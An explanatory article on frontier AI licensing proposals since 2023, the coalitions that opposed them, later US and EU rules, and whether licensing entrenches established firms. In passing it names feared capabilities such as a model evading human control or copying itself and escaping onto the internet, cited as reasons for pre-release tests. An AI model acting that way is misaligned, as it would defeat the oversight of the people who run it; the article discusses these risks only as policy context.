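# Shared opposition to frontier AI licensing from open-source, AI ethics, startup and civil-liberties voices

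## What a licence for frontier AI would have required

Frontier AI licensing would require a company to get a government's permission before it trains, releases or runs the most capable AI models. The idea entered American politics in May 2023, when Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, proposed it to a Senate subcommittee. Microsoft, a group of researchers and two senators took it up over the next four months. It was opposed by groups that are seldom allied: programmers and companies that publish AI models for anyone to download, AI ethics researchers who study discrimination and other present harms, advocates for startups, and civil libertarians. Their reasons differed, and some conflict. Neither the United States nor the European Union enacted such a licence, though both adopted weaker rules with a similar starting point.

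### The terms

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at the time. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, was the usual example when the debate began, but newer models have long since displaced it. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the most detailed of the early proposals, uses the term more narrowly, for highly capable general-purpose models that *could* have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety on a large scale, such as letting a non-expert make a new biological or chemical weapon, or evading human control. Because of the word "could", the definition covers models before anyone knows whether they are dangerous. Some of its authors would have preferred to leave danger out of the definition and cover any attempt to exceed existing capabilities, because otherwise a regulator has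 to judge how dangerous a model might be before it can say whether the rules apply.

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For scale, a chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to perform 10^26 of them, and ten thousand such chips would need a little under four months. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties begin. Such thresholds appeal to lawmakers because a developer knows a model's training compute before training starts, but people dispute whether they pick out the dangerous models.

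A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer of an open-weights model publishes them, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. A developer that keeps the weights private sells access through a website or an API (an interface that lets other programs send requests to the model), and can monitor how customers use the model and cut off their access.

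### One developer under different rules

Licensing is easy to confuse with milder kinds of regulation. An imaginary company, Northmoor, plans to start training a model in March with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and to publish the weights in October. In August, its staff discover that the model gives real help to someone trying to modify a pathogen. Who can stop Northmoor, and when, depends on the kind of regulation.

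A registration rule gives no official a say over the model. Northmoor must put its name and some facts about the model on an official list. The registrar can penalise it for failing to register, but may never hear about August.

Under a reporting rule, officials at least learn of the training run in March and the test result in August. They can warn the company, or use another power if they have one, but the rule itself does not let them hold back the October release.

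In an audit, outside experts examine the model or the company against a standard. If the law requires only that an audit take place, the company can publish the model's weights even if the auditors' opinion is damning.

Under liability, people the model has harmed can sue Northmoor in court, and the company must pay if they prove their case. That prospect may make it cautious in August, but the company still makes the decision itself.

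Under a stricter arrangement, the law sets safety standards and a supervisory authority enforces them with fines and, for grave breaches, exclusion from the market. Anderljung and colleagues class this as a step below licensing because it penalises non-compliance after the fact. An alert authority might intervene in September, but it would have to notice the problem and act first.

A licence reverses that burden. If the regime covers training, Northmoor cannot begin in March until the authority agrees. If it covers release, Northmoor cannot publish in October without further approval. The authority can refuse because of the August result, even if nobody has been harmed and no rule broken. If officials do nothing, the weights stay unreleased, whereas under every other rule Northmoor could publish them on schedule. Supporters want this default for dangerous models, but opponents fear it would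 apply to all other models too.

The authority can also withdraw a licence later. That would stop Northmoor from running the model on its own machines, but it would not affect copies that other people have already downloaded.

*Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), an analysis by a policy researcher at the RAND Corporation, distinguishes between licences for the data centre, the training run and the deployment. In its example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. A government could also issue a single licence with conditions for every stage, or license only deployment and refuse a licence to a developer whose training had been careless. Registration amounts to licensing if an authority can remove a company from the register and unregistered companies are banned from operating.

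### The proposals of 2023

At a hearing of the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology and the Law on 16 May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman and the other witnesses for two or three rules they would make. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman first proposed a regulator that would require a licence for work "above a certain scale of capabilities" and could later withdraw it. He also proposed audits by independent experts and tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as one for whether it can copy itself and escape onto the internet. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a threshold based on compute would be easiest, though the figure would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred a threshold based on capability, and offhand suggested the ability to manipulate a person's beliefs or behaviour and the ability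 to help create novel biological agents. He wanted startups, individual researchers and the open-source community to carry on under some lighter framework. He intended the licence for the approach to artificial general intelligence, not for what models could do in 2023.

Altman's prepared statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (2023), is softer. In it, he asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for developing and releasing models above a capability threshold. Registration would do little to stop Northmoor, so including it as an alternative to licensing leaves open how restrictive the requirements would be.

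The other two witnesses took positions that lasted. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI companies, wanted a procedure like that of the Food and Drug Administration, the American drug regulator. Before wide deployment, a developer would have to make a safety case and explain why the benefits outweigh the harms. This is pre-market approval, which requires a developer to prove to an authority that a product is safe before anyone sells or uses it. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for use-based rules, which depend on what people use an AI system for, whatever its size. According to the U.S. Senate transcript, she told Senator Lindsey Graham that she did not think a new agency was necessary, although she allowed that some tools might need a licence.

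Nine days after the hearing, Microsoft endorsed Altman's call in a white paper, *Governing AI*, and gave much more detail about how licensing would work. A new regulator would license both the training and the deployment of "highly capable" models. Microsoft proposed starting with a compute threshold, which it considered an imperfect proxy and unlikely to last, and soon replacing it with one based on capabilities. Applicants would have to give notice of large training runs, assess the risks, submit to testing by internal and outside experts, and pass checkpoints along the way. They would also have to keep monitoring the model after release.

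The company also wanted licences for the data centres that house such models, with conditions on cybersecurity and physical security. Developers could choose among licensed operators or qualify to run their own centre. Operators would in some cases check customers' identities, as banks do, and might report any use of computing power that looked like a large training run. A regulator with these powers could block the training, the deployment or the data centre. Microsoft's diagram of the scheme allows deployment only in a licensed data centre. Taken literally, this would rule out open weights for every model above the licensing threshold, because people can run a downloaded model anywhere. The company did not state this conclusion explicitly, but it did say that many experts regard secrecy of the weights as essential to security.

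*Frontier AI Regulation* followed in July. Its 24 authors came from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and policy institutes, and they cautioned that authorship did not imply agreement with every claim. They called for a process to set safety standards, reporting that lets regulators see what developers are doing, and some way to secure compliance. They discussed licensing only as a way to secure compliance, where it was the strictest option after voluntary certification and supervisory enforcement. Developers would need a licence for wide deployment and "potentially" for development. The authors cited medicines as a precedent for licensing deployment, and two precedents for licensing development, namely experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before test flights, and the American programme under which people who hold dangerous pathogens must register and accept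 inspections.

Under this plan, an authority could block the release of a model whose developer had not met the standards. In the worst case, the standards would call for the developer not to deploy the model and to consider deleting it. A licence to train could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before training begins. The authors left open which agency should decide. They listed 10^26 FLOP, perhaps more than any model had used by then, as one of several possible triggers for the licence requirement, but made no firm recommendation.

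Anderljung and colleagues also identified a gap in any such threshold. One developer could publish a model trained with slightly less compute than the limit, and another could train it further until the total exceeded the limit. To close the gap, they suggested minimal requirements on publishing models that used a tenth or a hundredth of the threshold. This is one of the paper's more consequential proposals for developers of open-weights models, because it would extend the rules well below the frontier.

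The authors doubted that the systems of 2023 warranted a licence. The dangers they listed in their own scheme included the concentration of power in licensed companies, abuse by governments, and regulatory capture, where a rule or regulator is shaped to serve the regulated companies instead of the public. Opponents later made the same points much more forcefully.

The last of the four proposals came from Congress. In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, who led the subcommittee that had heard Altman testify, released a short framework for legislation. The text from Blumenthal's office would require companies to register with an independent oversight body if they developed "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models (e.g., GPT-4)" or models for high-risk situations such as facial recognition. A licence would depend on risk management, testing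 before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. The body could audit applicants, and its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. Companies would also face liability, and injured people would have a right to sue.

This trigger was both wider and vaguer than the others. The senators gave no compute figure. They named GPT-4, which was already on sale and belonged to the generation of models that Altman had told them to leave alone. They also included facial recognition, which has little to do with frontier AI. They did not say whether the oversight body could refuse a company's registration, the training of a particular model or its release. The Center for AI Policy, a supportive advocacy group, wrote in *Strengths of Hawley and Blumenthal's Framework* that any bill must include specific criteria for the systems that need a licence. Microsoft's *Developing and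 deploying AI responsibly* said the senators had embraced many of the company's own principles. In September 2024, AGORA, an archive of AI laws, still listed the framework as proposed and not enacted in its entry *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*. The two senators later introduced a narrower bill on testing before deployment, described in MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

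### The case for asking permission first

The argument for a licence starts from the difficulty of controlling a model after its release. Nobody can recall published weights, and even restricted weights can leak. In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a language model whose weights it gave only to researchers who applied for them. Within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues recount, users had posted the weights on several websites. Keeping a model behind an API delays its spread, but their survey of the field found that other developers commonly matched or improved on a newly announced result within one or two years, and someone could steal the model sooner. The leading models of 2023 cost tens of millions of dollars to create and far less to run, so many more people could misuse such a model than could build one. Some of them would be criminals or hostile governments, whom no regulator can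 discipline.

Developers do not fully know what the models they release can do. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew, and users keep finding others after release. For example, asking a model to reason step by step turned out to improve its performance considerably. Rules confined to hospitals, banks or power stations would miss a dangerous ability that surfaced elsewhere.

If a dangerous capability can go unnoticed, the model can spread before anyone notices, and the harm cannot be undone, then the last chance to prevent the harm comes before release. A fine imposed afterwards punishes Northmoor but leaves the copies in circulation. Lawsuits are also inadequate at this scale, because no company could pay for a pandemic. Once the damages exceed everything the company owns, a larger catastrophe costs it nothing more, so the threat of being sued stops growing with the harm. Anderljung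 and colleagues limit their proposal to harms of this class, for which remedies after the event are not enough. Smith extends this reasoning to training, because a foreign government could steal a model from a poorly secured data centre before anyone has applied to deploy it. A licence for deployment alone would not cover that risk.

Licensing is common in other industries. Airlines, drug makers, banks and power companies all need some form of prior permission, and at the hearing Senator Graham made the comparison with nuclear plants, which nobody may build without a licence.

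All of this is conditional, as supporters mostly admitted. In July 2023 Anderljung and colleagues did not believe that any general-purpose model available at the time had capabilities as severe as those they worried about. They also assumed that frontier training would stay expensive. If millions of people could do it, licensing would no longer involve only a few applicants, and they conceded that governments might then have to put more effort into regulating uses and building defences.

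The weakest part of licensing is probably the test an authority would need to tell dangerous models from safe ones in advance. In January 2024 Smith, who favours licensing, described the science of AI evaluation as being in its infancy, and concluded that rigorous testing was all the more necessary. One could as easily conclude that licensing officers would be guessing, and would either approve dangerous models or delay many harmless ones. Better tests would weaken that objection but not remove it, since somebody would still have to decide how much risk is too much. But opponents still need to answer the argument that later penalties come too late for irreversible harm, and the fact that a licensing authority might err does not answer it.

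### What became law

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, adopted the figure of 10^26 operations. It told the Department of Commerce to require reports from companies that were training, or intended to train, a model with more compute than that. The reports had to cover the training, the protection of the weights and the results of safety tests. Two months later, Smith described these as reporting requirements under the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. Smith argued that policymakers should consider licensing as a further step. Under the order, Northmoor would have had to report its August result, and could then have published in October. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

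The European Union's AI Act, which remains in force, sets a threshold ten times lower. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has high-impact capabilities and therefore poses systemic risk, meaning risk of large-scale harm across the Union. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks, and may argue that its model is an exception. Unless that argument succeeds, the provider must evaluate the model, including by simulated attacks, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, and the Act gave the Commission the power to enforce them with fines from 2 August 2026.

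The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This supervisory power is the closest either law came to a licence, but a provider that has done its assessments still needs nobody's approval to release a model. Northmoor would release its weights in October unless the Commission acted first.

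## Who objected and what they signed together

The critics of licensing fall roughly into four camps, though many belong to more than one. Andrew Ng, a researcher who helped found Google's AI lab, backs startups and defends open models. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, promotes open-source software and campaigns for privacy.

| Camp | Leading voices | Main reason for objecting | What they wanted instead |
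|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weights advocates | Mark Surman (Mozilla), Yann LeCun (Meta), Stella Biderman (EleutherAI) | A few large companies would become AI's gatekeepers | For Mozilla, binding rules that leave room for open release, shared liability and a federal privacy law |
| AI ethics researchers | Amba Kak (AI Now), Joy Buolamwini (Algorithmic Justice League), Abeba Birhane, Deborah Raji | Fear of future catastrophe draws attention from harms people already suffer | Action against discriminatory algorithms, facial recognition and similar harms |
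| Startup advocates | Ben Horowitz and Martin Casado (Andreessen Horowitz), Garry Tan (Y Combinator), Andrew Ng | Only the largest companies could afford to comply | Fewer barriers to entry and more public investment |
| Civil libertarians | Alexandra Reeve Givens (Center for Democracy & Technology), Corynne McSherry (Electronic Frontier Foundation), Brett Solomon (Access Now) | Limits on publishing models restrict the sharing of information and outside scrutiny | Rules for applications of AI, with civil-rights agencies involved in making them |

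Biden's executive order of October 2023 divided these people early, although it only required developers to report on their largest training runs. Horowitz told Axios, in *AI startups and academics get louder in DC* (2024), that parts of it were "stunningly obviously regulatory capture". Casado, a partner at his venture capital firm, objected in a Press Herald story that reporting to the government would probably make new technology harder and more expensive to develop. But the Tech Oversight Project (2023), which campaigns against the power of large technology companies, joined 19 other advocacy groups in commending the order. They thanked Vice President Kamala Harris for putting current harms ahead of "industry-led talking points". Mozilla also welcomed much of it. People who object to a reporting duty would presumably object to a licence too, but the groups that praised the order clearly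 did not oppose government oversight itself.

In *America's Little Tech Imperative*, the American Innovators Network, which lobbies for startups, calls for public investment to match China's and an end to "redundant oversight".

### The Joint Statement of 2023

Mozilla's *Joint Statement on AI Safety and Openness* appeared in the same week as Biden's order and the British government's AI Safety Summit. More than 1,500 people had signed it by 7 November, and the total later reached 1,821.

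The signatories came from all four camps. They included LeCun, Ng, Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz, and Arthur Mensch, the head of Mistral, a French startup that publishes open weights. Kak, whose institute studies the power of the technology industry, also signed, as did Buolamwini, who exposed racial and gender bias in facial recognition, and Birhane and Raji, who examine training data and audit algorithms. Reeve Givens, McSherry and Solomon came from three civil-liberties organisations. The digital ministers of France and Taiwan signed too, and they almost certainly did not mean to reject all regulation.

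It is less clear what these people agreed on. In the one-page text, the signatories call for "openness, transparency, and broad access" as a global priority. They concede that malicious people can abuse open models, but argue that the same is true of proprietary technology and that public access and scrutiny make technology safer. They call it naive or even dangerous to think that tight, proprietary control is "the only path to protecting us from society-scale harm". They also warn that a rush towards "the wrong kind of regulation" can concentrate power and hurt competition.

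They want openness to help independent researchers understand what AI systems can do and what harm they cause. They also want it to increase public scrutiny, partly by helping regulators adopt tools to monitor large AI systems, and to lower the barriers for newcomers who want to build AI responsibly.

The signatories never mention licences, compute thresholds or pre-market approval. They also don't say which regulation would be "the wrong kind", so a signatory may have had licensing in mind or something else entirely. They deny that proprietary control is the "only" path to safety, but a person can agree with that and still think a few models are too dangerous to publish. The passage on monitoring even leaves room for official supervision of large models, which a registration or reporting rule could support.

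The signatories also acknowledge "different views on how open source AI should be managed and released". Licensing open-weights models would require settling that disagreement. The signatories would probably have disagreed about Northmoor, the imaginary company whose staff discover in August that its model can help someone modify a pathogen. Without contradicting the statement, one signatory could want officials to stop the October release, while another could want it to go ahead so that outside researchers could study the weights.

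A signature is therefore weak evidence that someone opposed every form of licensing. It is better evidence that they opposed the broadest schemes, such as Microsoft's plan to confine highly capable models to licensed data centres, because those are hard to reconcile with a call for broad access.

Individual signatories' other writings provide firmer evidence. In *AI Insight Forum*, a submission to senators on 8 November, Mozilla Foundation president Surman (2023) warned that a "restrictive licensing regime" would favour a few dominant companies over startups and open-source developers. Mozilla's *A Third Way on AI* (2023), published the day before, had explicitly criticised the licensing of large language models. It quoted two computer scientists, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who thought licensing would increase concentration and might worsen the risks. Narayanan had signed the Joint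 Statement.

But Surman wrote that binding rules could apply to open-source developers too, and he distinguished a ban on open source from "minimum criteria of responsible release" for every project. It is not obvious how far such criteria would differ from a light licence, since that would depend on whether a developer could judge for itself that it had met them or had to convince an authority first.

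### From the White House to the Commerce Department

Andreessen Horowitz sent Biden a letter about the order within days of its signing. The signatories were mostly investors, founders and engineers. The Press Herald named Mensch, Amjad Masad of the coding startup Replit, and Tobi Lütke, head of the e-commerce company Shopify. Lütke had responded to the order by tweeting that "AI regulation is a terrible idea". None of the three speaks for an AI ethics or civil-liberties organisation.

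McNamara (2023), an engineer who says he signed the letter, gives a second-hand account of it in *Open Source AI*. He says the signatories complained that the order's definitions were too broad and could restrict open-source development, and asked the administration to keep talking to them. If his account is right, they were objecting to a much weaker rule than a licence, which makes their letter stronger evidence of opposition to licensing than the Joint Statement, even though its immediate target was different.

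Mensch and LeCun signed both texts, joining Kak and Buolamwini in praising openness in one and investors in attacking an order that many advocates of regulating AI's present harms welcomed in the other. Signers also don't always weigh every sentence. John Carmack, a well-known programmer, signed the letter to Biden, which falsely claimed that recent advances had solved the problem of AI models being opaque. After critics pointed this out, he said he had not proofread the letter.

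The next letter had more varied supporters and more definite demands. Biden had told the Commerce Department to gather views on the risks and benefits of models with widely available weights. In March 2024, Mozilla and the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT) drafted a response to Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, and nearly 50 people and organisations signed it. According to Mozilla (2024), the signatories included science-policy think tanks, campaigners against housing discrimination and prominent computer scientists. Kevin Bankston of CDT said they ranged from progressive groups to "more market-oriented groups". CDT (2024) cites the letter under Accountable Tech's name, a campaign group critical of the big platforms.

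The signatories wanted the government to judge open models by their marginal risk, meaning the risk they add compared with closed models. They thought the evidence for such added risk was limited. Where openness did increase risk, they thought rules for deploying AI systems would work better than restrictions on sharing information about models. They also asked for public research into open approaches and better standards for testing and release. R Street Institute's *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* ends with a request to involve agencies responsible for competition, civil rights and science, as well as national security agencies.

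Some of the case rested on auditing. A footnote in the Open Source Initiative's *Civil Society Letter on Openness for NTIA Process* (2024) cites research by Stephen Casper and colleagues, who found that an auditor with access to a model's weights can attack and interpret it more thoroughly than one who can only send it requests. This is a good reason to give auditors the weights but a weaker reason to publish them, since a developer could give access to selected auditors and keep the model private. Publication would, however, stop the developer from choosing who scrutinizes the model.

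The preference for rules about applications bears directly on licensing, because the main proposals of 2023 attached duties to the model itself. It is also in tension with Surman's submission four months earlier, in which he told senators to be sceptical of claims that AI should be regulated only where companies deploy it, since some risks, such as bias, enter a model during its original development. The two positions are compatible if Mozilla wanted developers to be responsible for faults in their models but did not want the state to restrict publication. The consultation was about published weights, so the letter's supporters did not have to decide whether OpenAI should need a licence for a model it kept private.

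### The letters of July 2026

By the summer of 2026, the immediate worry had shifted from licences to Chinese models. Two Chinese companies, Z.ai and Moonshot AI, had released open-weights models that rivalled those of American labs, according to The Business Times' *Silicon Valley divided over restricting Chinese AI*. Anthropic and OpenAI accused Chinese companies of improper distillation, or training one model on another's outputs. Officials in Washington were considering a response.

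On 22 July, a group calling itself the Little Tech Association wrote to the administration asking it not to limit access to Chinese open-weights models. The letter was on behalf of 179 startups, according to the newsletter AI Central. They were concerned mainly as customers, because they can run these models for less than American labs charge for access to theirs. One founder told Semafor (*US tech firms debate curbs on Chinese AI*, 2026) that without the Chinese models, "There'll be hundreds of companies that instantly die".

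Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies followed two days later with an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Microsoft, 2026). Its signatures grew from 25 to more than 270 by 3 August, mostly from companies. The signatories asked for more computing power for startups and researchers, shared datasets and evaluation tools, and no "premature restrictions" on open models. They admitted that nobody can control weights after release, but argued that defenders against cyberattacks need models comparable to the attackers'. They wanted legal remedies for unlawful copying of closed models, without a general restriction on distillation.

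They went further than the Joint Statement in one respect, by asking for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". Read strictly, that wording would exclude most forms of pre-market approval, which are meant to prevent harms that have not yet occurred.

Microsoft and OpenAI both signed the letter, three years after each had called for licensing. Neither the text nor their signatures show that they had stopped supporting government checks. The Business Times reported that in June OpenAI had urged the administration to require government-supervised security evaluations of new models. People familiar with its lobbying also said it had raised concerns with regulators about Chinese open models. Since OpenAI could sign this letter while asking for mandatory evaluations, a signature on the vaguer 2023 statement hardly proves that the signatory opposed every form of prior review.

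The list of 3 August includes Mozilla, EleutherAI and the Linux Foundation, along with Meta, Mistral, Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz, but no major AI ethics or civil-liberties organisation. AI Now, the Algorithmic Justice League, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, CDT and Access Now are absent, as is the Open Source Initiative, which contributed to the 2024 letter. Open-weights and startup advocates appeared together again, and Mozilla came closest to representing the other two camps.

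The organisations missing from the 2026 letter may not have changed their minds. People signed the 2023 statement as individuals, which is easier than getting an organisation's endorsement, and the organisers of the 2026 letter may have approached only businesses and software groups. But the missing groups also had less reason to sign, because the case now rested on American leadership, lower costs and customers' control over their technology. The letter does not mention discrimination, civil rights or privacy.

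### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic was the only frontier lab to decline, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weights models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models would do nothing about his main fears, because an authoritarian government could train a powerful model in secret and criminals would ignore the ban.

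He proposed stricter controls on advanced chip sales to China, action against industrial-scale distillation, and mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. AI Central observed that these measures matched Anthropic's commercial position, since the first two protect investment in frontier models. This overlap is a reason to examine his claims closely, but it doesn't settle whether they are true.

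Amodei agreed with the letter's signatories that open weights widen access, give customers more control and, in at least some uses, strengthen competition. He disagreed that wide access must help defenders more than attackers. His main counterexample was biology, where a capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while vaccines and other defences would take years to produce and distribute even in the best case. He wanted tests before release to decide such questions and did not assume that every open model would fail.

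Amodei's testing proposal is close to what Altman described in 2023. It would cover the most capable models, and he approved of industry proposals to exempt less capable ones, such as those from startups and universities. But he did not specify who would judge the test results or what would happen after a bad one. If an official had to approve the results before release, the rule would amount to a licensing requirement.

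## Whether licensing protects established companies

People in all four camps have argued that only large companies could afford to comply with licensing, so it would shield them from smaller rivals. This entrenchment argument has five steps.

1. Much of the cost of a licence is fixed, meaning that a company pays about the same amount whatever its size.
2. A fixed cost takes a larger share of a small company's revenue.
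3. Officials who decide what applicants must prove will depend on advice from the companies that already build the most advanced models.
4. Some developers will give up or never start, so fewer will remain.
5. A market with only a few developers is harmful in itself.

A critic can accept some of these steps without the others, and the main critics emphasise different ones.

### Who relies on which step

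Startup investors emphasise costs and lobbying. Andreessen (2023), a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, compared the debate about AI to the one about Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. As he tells it, Baptists supported Prohibition because they sincerely thought alcohol immoral, while bootleggers supported it because they stood to get rich by selling alcohol illegally. He likens people who sincerely fear AI to the Baptists and companies that would profit from regulation to the bootleggers, and he expects the bootleggers to win. According to SiliconANGLE (2023), he thinks they usually get "regulatory capture, insulation from competition, the formation of a cartel".

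Andreessen described the barrier more concretely on a podcast, Confino (2023) reported in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies' that want to regulate*. He said a company would need "fleets of lawyers and policy-affairs people", former officials on its payroll and long compliance checklists. He thought the large companies wanted protection from open-source developers as well as from startups. His firm declined to tell Confino which companies he meant.

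Andreessen's example was the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He argued that lawyers and lobbyists had a large part in writing it and that the giant banks emerged as powerful as ever. But those banks were already dominant before the law, so their survival shows that it did not break them up, not that it protected them. Andreessen also had interests on both sides of the market, as an investor in startups and a board member of Meta, which was preparing to release LLaMA for commercial use.

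In October 2023 Andrew Ng told an Australian newspaper that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and were therefore spreading fear of human extinction, according to LinuxInsider's *AI Expert Claims Big Tech Using Fear of AI*. This claim about motive, if correct, would explain why some companies wanted strict rules, but it would not establish that the rules would reduce competition from open source.

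Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor rely most on the claim that concentration is harmful. In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, they argue that licensing would leave only a handful of companies able to build the most advanced models, which would worsen several of the risks people hope to reduce. They also doubt that governments could enforce licensing.

Researchers and advocacy groups make this argument too, not just investors. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, a law review article mostly by Stanford researchers, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) warn that heavy requirements could be too expensive for smaller developers. They cite Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation and a submission from AI Now, so a civil-liberties group and an AI ethics group had both raised the issue by the summer of 2023.

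### What a fixed cost does

Suppose a licence costs every holder $2 million a year for staff, testing and paperwork. Both this figure and the higher one in the last column are invented for illustration.

| Company's yearly revenue | Share taken by a $2 million cost | Share taken by a $50 million cost |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 20% | 500% |
| $500 million | 0.4% | 10% |
| $10 billion | 0.02% | 0.5% |

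Without an exemption, a $2 million licensing cost takes up a thousand times more of the smallest company's revenue than of the largest's. If the law exempts companies with revenue below $500 million, the small company pays nothing, and companies at or above the limit pay at most 0.4% of their revenue. That would hardly stop anyone from growing. If the cost were $50 million a year, though, a company that reached the limit would lose 10% of its revenue and might prefer to stay just below it. An exemption therefore solves the problem only if the cost is a small share of revenue for a company at the limit.

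Nobody can reliably estimate what a licence would cost without knowing which tests it would require. Guha and colleagues draw a comparison with medicine, citing a study that put the median cost of bringing a new drug to market at $1.141 billion. That figure covers research and development, some of which a drug company would have to do even if it needed nobody's approval, so regulation adds less than that, probably much less.

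Waiting for a license could cost a company more than the paperwork. In 2018, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a median of 10.1 months to review a standard drug application, according to figures that Guha and colleagues cite. A startup that has no other product and spends $1 million a month would spend about $10 million during a review that long, while an established company could keep selling its earlier models.

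A licensing delay would still cost an established developer money. *What Should Be Done*, a commentary from July 2026, points out that developers recover a significant fraction of a frontier model's enormous training cost in the few months after release. If a review takes up those months, a competitor may have caught up by the time the model goes on sale. Updates add to the problem, because a regulator has to decide how large a change requires a new application, and companies that update their models often would face that question most. Delay is more likely to put a startup out of business, but it also gives frontier developers a strong reason to oppose licensing.

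Another reason the entrenchment argument is weaker at the frontier is that the price of computing power already keeps most rivals out. A $2 million licence would add 4% to the cost of a $50 million training run, and a company that cannot raise $2 million could not raise $50 million either.

The argument is much stronger against a broad licence. The Blumenthal–Hawley framework, for example, extended to facial recognition, which a small company might build cheaply. Hawley himself told Axios in July 2023 that he did not want a "hugely onerous regime that only the major corporate players can comply with", because that would defeat the purpose. He was already worried that AI would transfer power to the biggest corporations, and he had in mind something closer to a disclosure rule with some guardrails. Blumenthal said there was a way to let companies with fewer resources comply, but did not say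 what it was.

The drawback of Hawley's answer is that a light test, though it costs little to pass, is also less likely to stop a dangerous model. As a licence becomes more like a disclosure requirement, the objection that it entrenches established companies weakens, but so does the case for having a licence at all.

Established companies did not all want licensing, and the large ones evidently disagreed about whether it would help them. IBM warned the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle" to the chain of businesses that build, adapt and sell AI. IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. Stability AI, a smaller developer of open models, feared a rule that would let "a handful of firms" continue advanced research while making it difficult or impossible for others to take part.

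### Exempting startups

Supporters of frontier regulation usually reply that small companies would not need a licence. Altman said so in 2023, and Axios reported that Microsoft's white paper was aimed at only a small number of very advanced models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, arguing that frontier laws should apply to large developers as companies, regardless of the model or its use. Exempting small companies would almost completely answer the complaint about their compliance costs.

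But small companies can also build dangerous models. Guha and colleagues make this point about a 2023 bill by Senators Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham, which would have required licenses only for platforms with enough users and sales to count as dominant. OpenAI was relatively obscure before it released ChatGPT, so this test could have missed the company whose product started the debate. Lawmakers who want to protect startups must either accept this gap or judge small developers by what their models can do.

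Most AI startups build products on other companies' models rather than training frontier models themselves, so an exemption for developers does not settle whether licensing would harm these startups. A startup with $10 million in revenue might spend $3 million a year on access to a model. If its supplier has $10 billion in revenue and passes on its whole $2 million licensing cost, prices rise by 0.02% and the startup pays an extra $600. If licensing instead drives out enough suppliers to raise prices by 20%, the startup pays an extra $600,000. These numbers are also invented, but they show that a startup has far more to fear from losing a choice of suppliers than from covering its supplier's licensing costs.

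Open weights give startups an alternative to buying access from a large laboratory. Microsoft's plan would confine highly capable models to licensed data centres, so a startup exempt from every duty could still lose the right to run such a model on its own machines. A startup that modified a model might also need a licence if the extra training took the model over the threshold. In July 2026, 179 startups worried about this kind of loss asked Washington not to restrict Chinese models. Their letter concerned a different policy, but it shows why startups that would never apply for a licence could oppose licensing.

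The reply about exemptions works if the licence covers a few frontier developers and leaves customers with plenty of other models. It fails if the rule removes the open models that startups depend on, because startups would lose those models even if they were exempt themselves.

### Who would write the test

A licensing authority has to know what makes a model dangerous before it can write a safety test, and frontier developers hold much of that knowledge. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that regulatory capture is more likely because the technology changes quickly, companies know more about it than officials do, and a few companies control most of the resources. Policymakers who recognise their own ignorance turn to those companies for help, but the companies have a stake in the advice they give.

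*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that licensing can protect established companies without bribery. Officials might, for instance, adopt one laboratory's test procedure as the national standard because it is the best available. That laboratory would already have the staff and software to run the test, while its rivals would have to reorganise their work around it, even if their own methods were just as safe.

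The same paper identifies other groups that could pressure a central AI regulator, including schools, health care providers, banks, lawyers and media companies, which AI might threaten. They could want fewer licences or slower approval, which would hurt OpenAI too. A captured regulator might therefore protect established companies outside the AI industry.

Guha and colleagues consider licensing particularly susceptible to regulatory capture. Their evidence comes from occupational licensing, where research has linked lobbying by physicians' groups to a higher chance that a state licenses health care work. This is reasonable evidence that insiders sometimes want licensing and get it, but it hardly shows how much influence AI companies would have over a new authority. They also cite studies that found better service after licensing reached previously unregulated parts of health care. Licensing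 can benefit insiders and protect the public at the same time, so evidence that it entrenches insiders does not by itself show that its harms outweigh its benefits.

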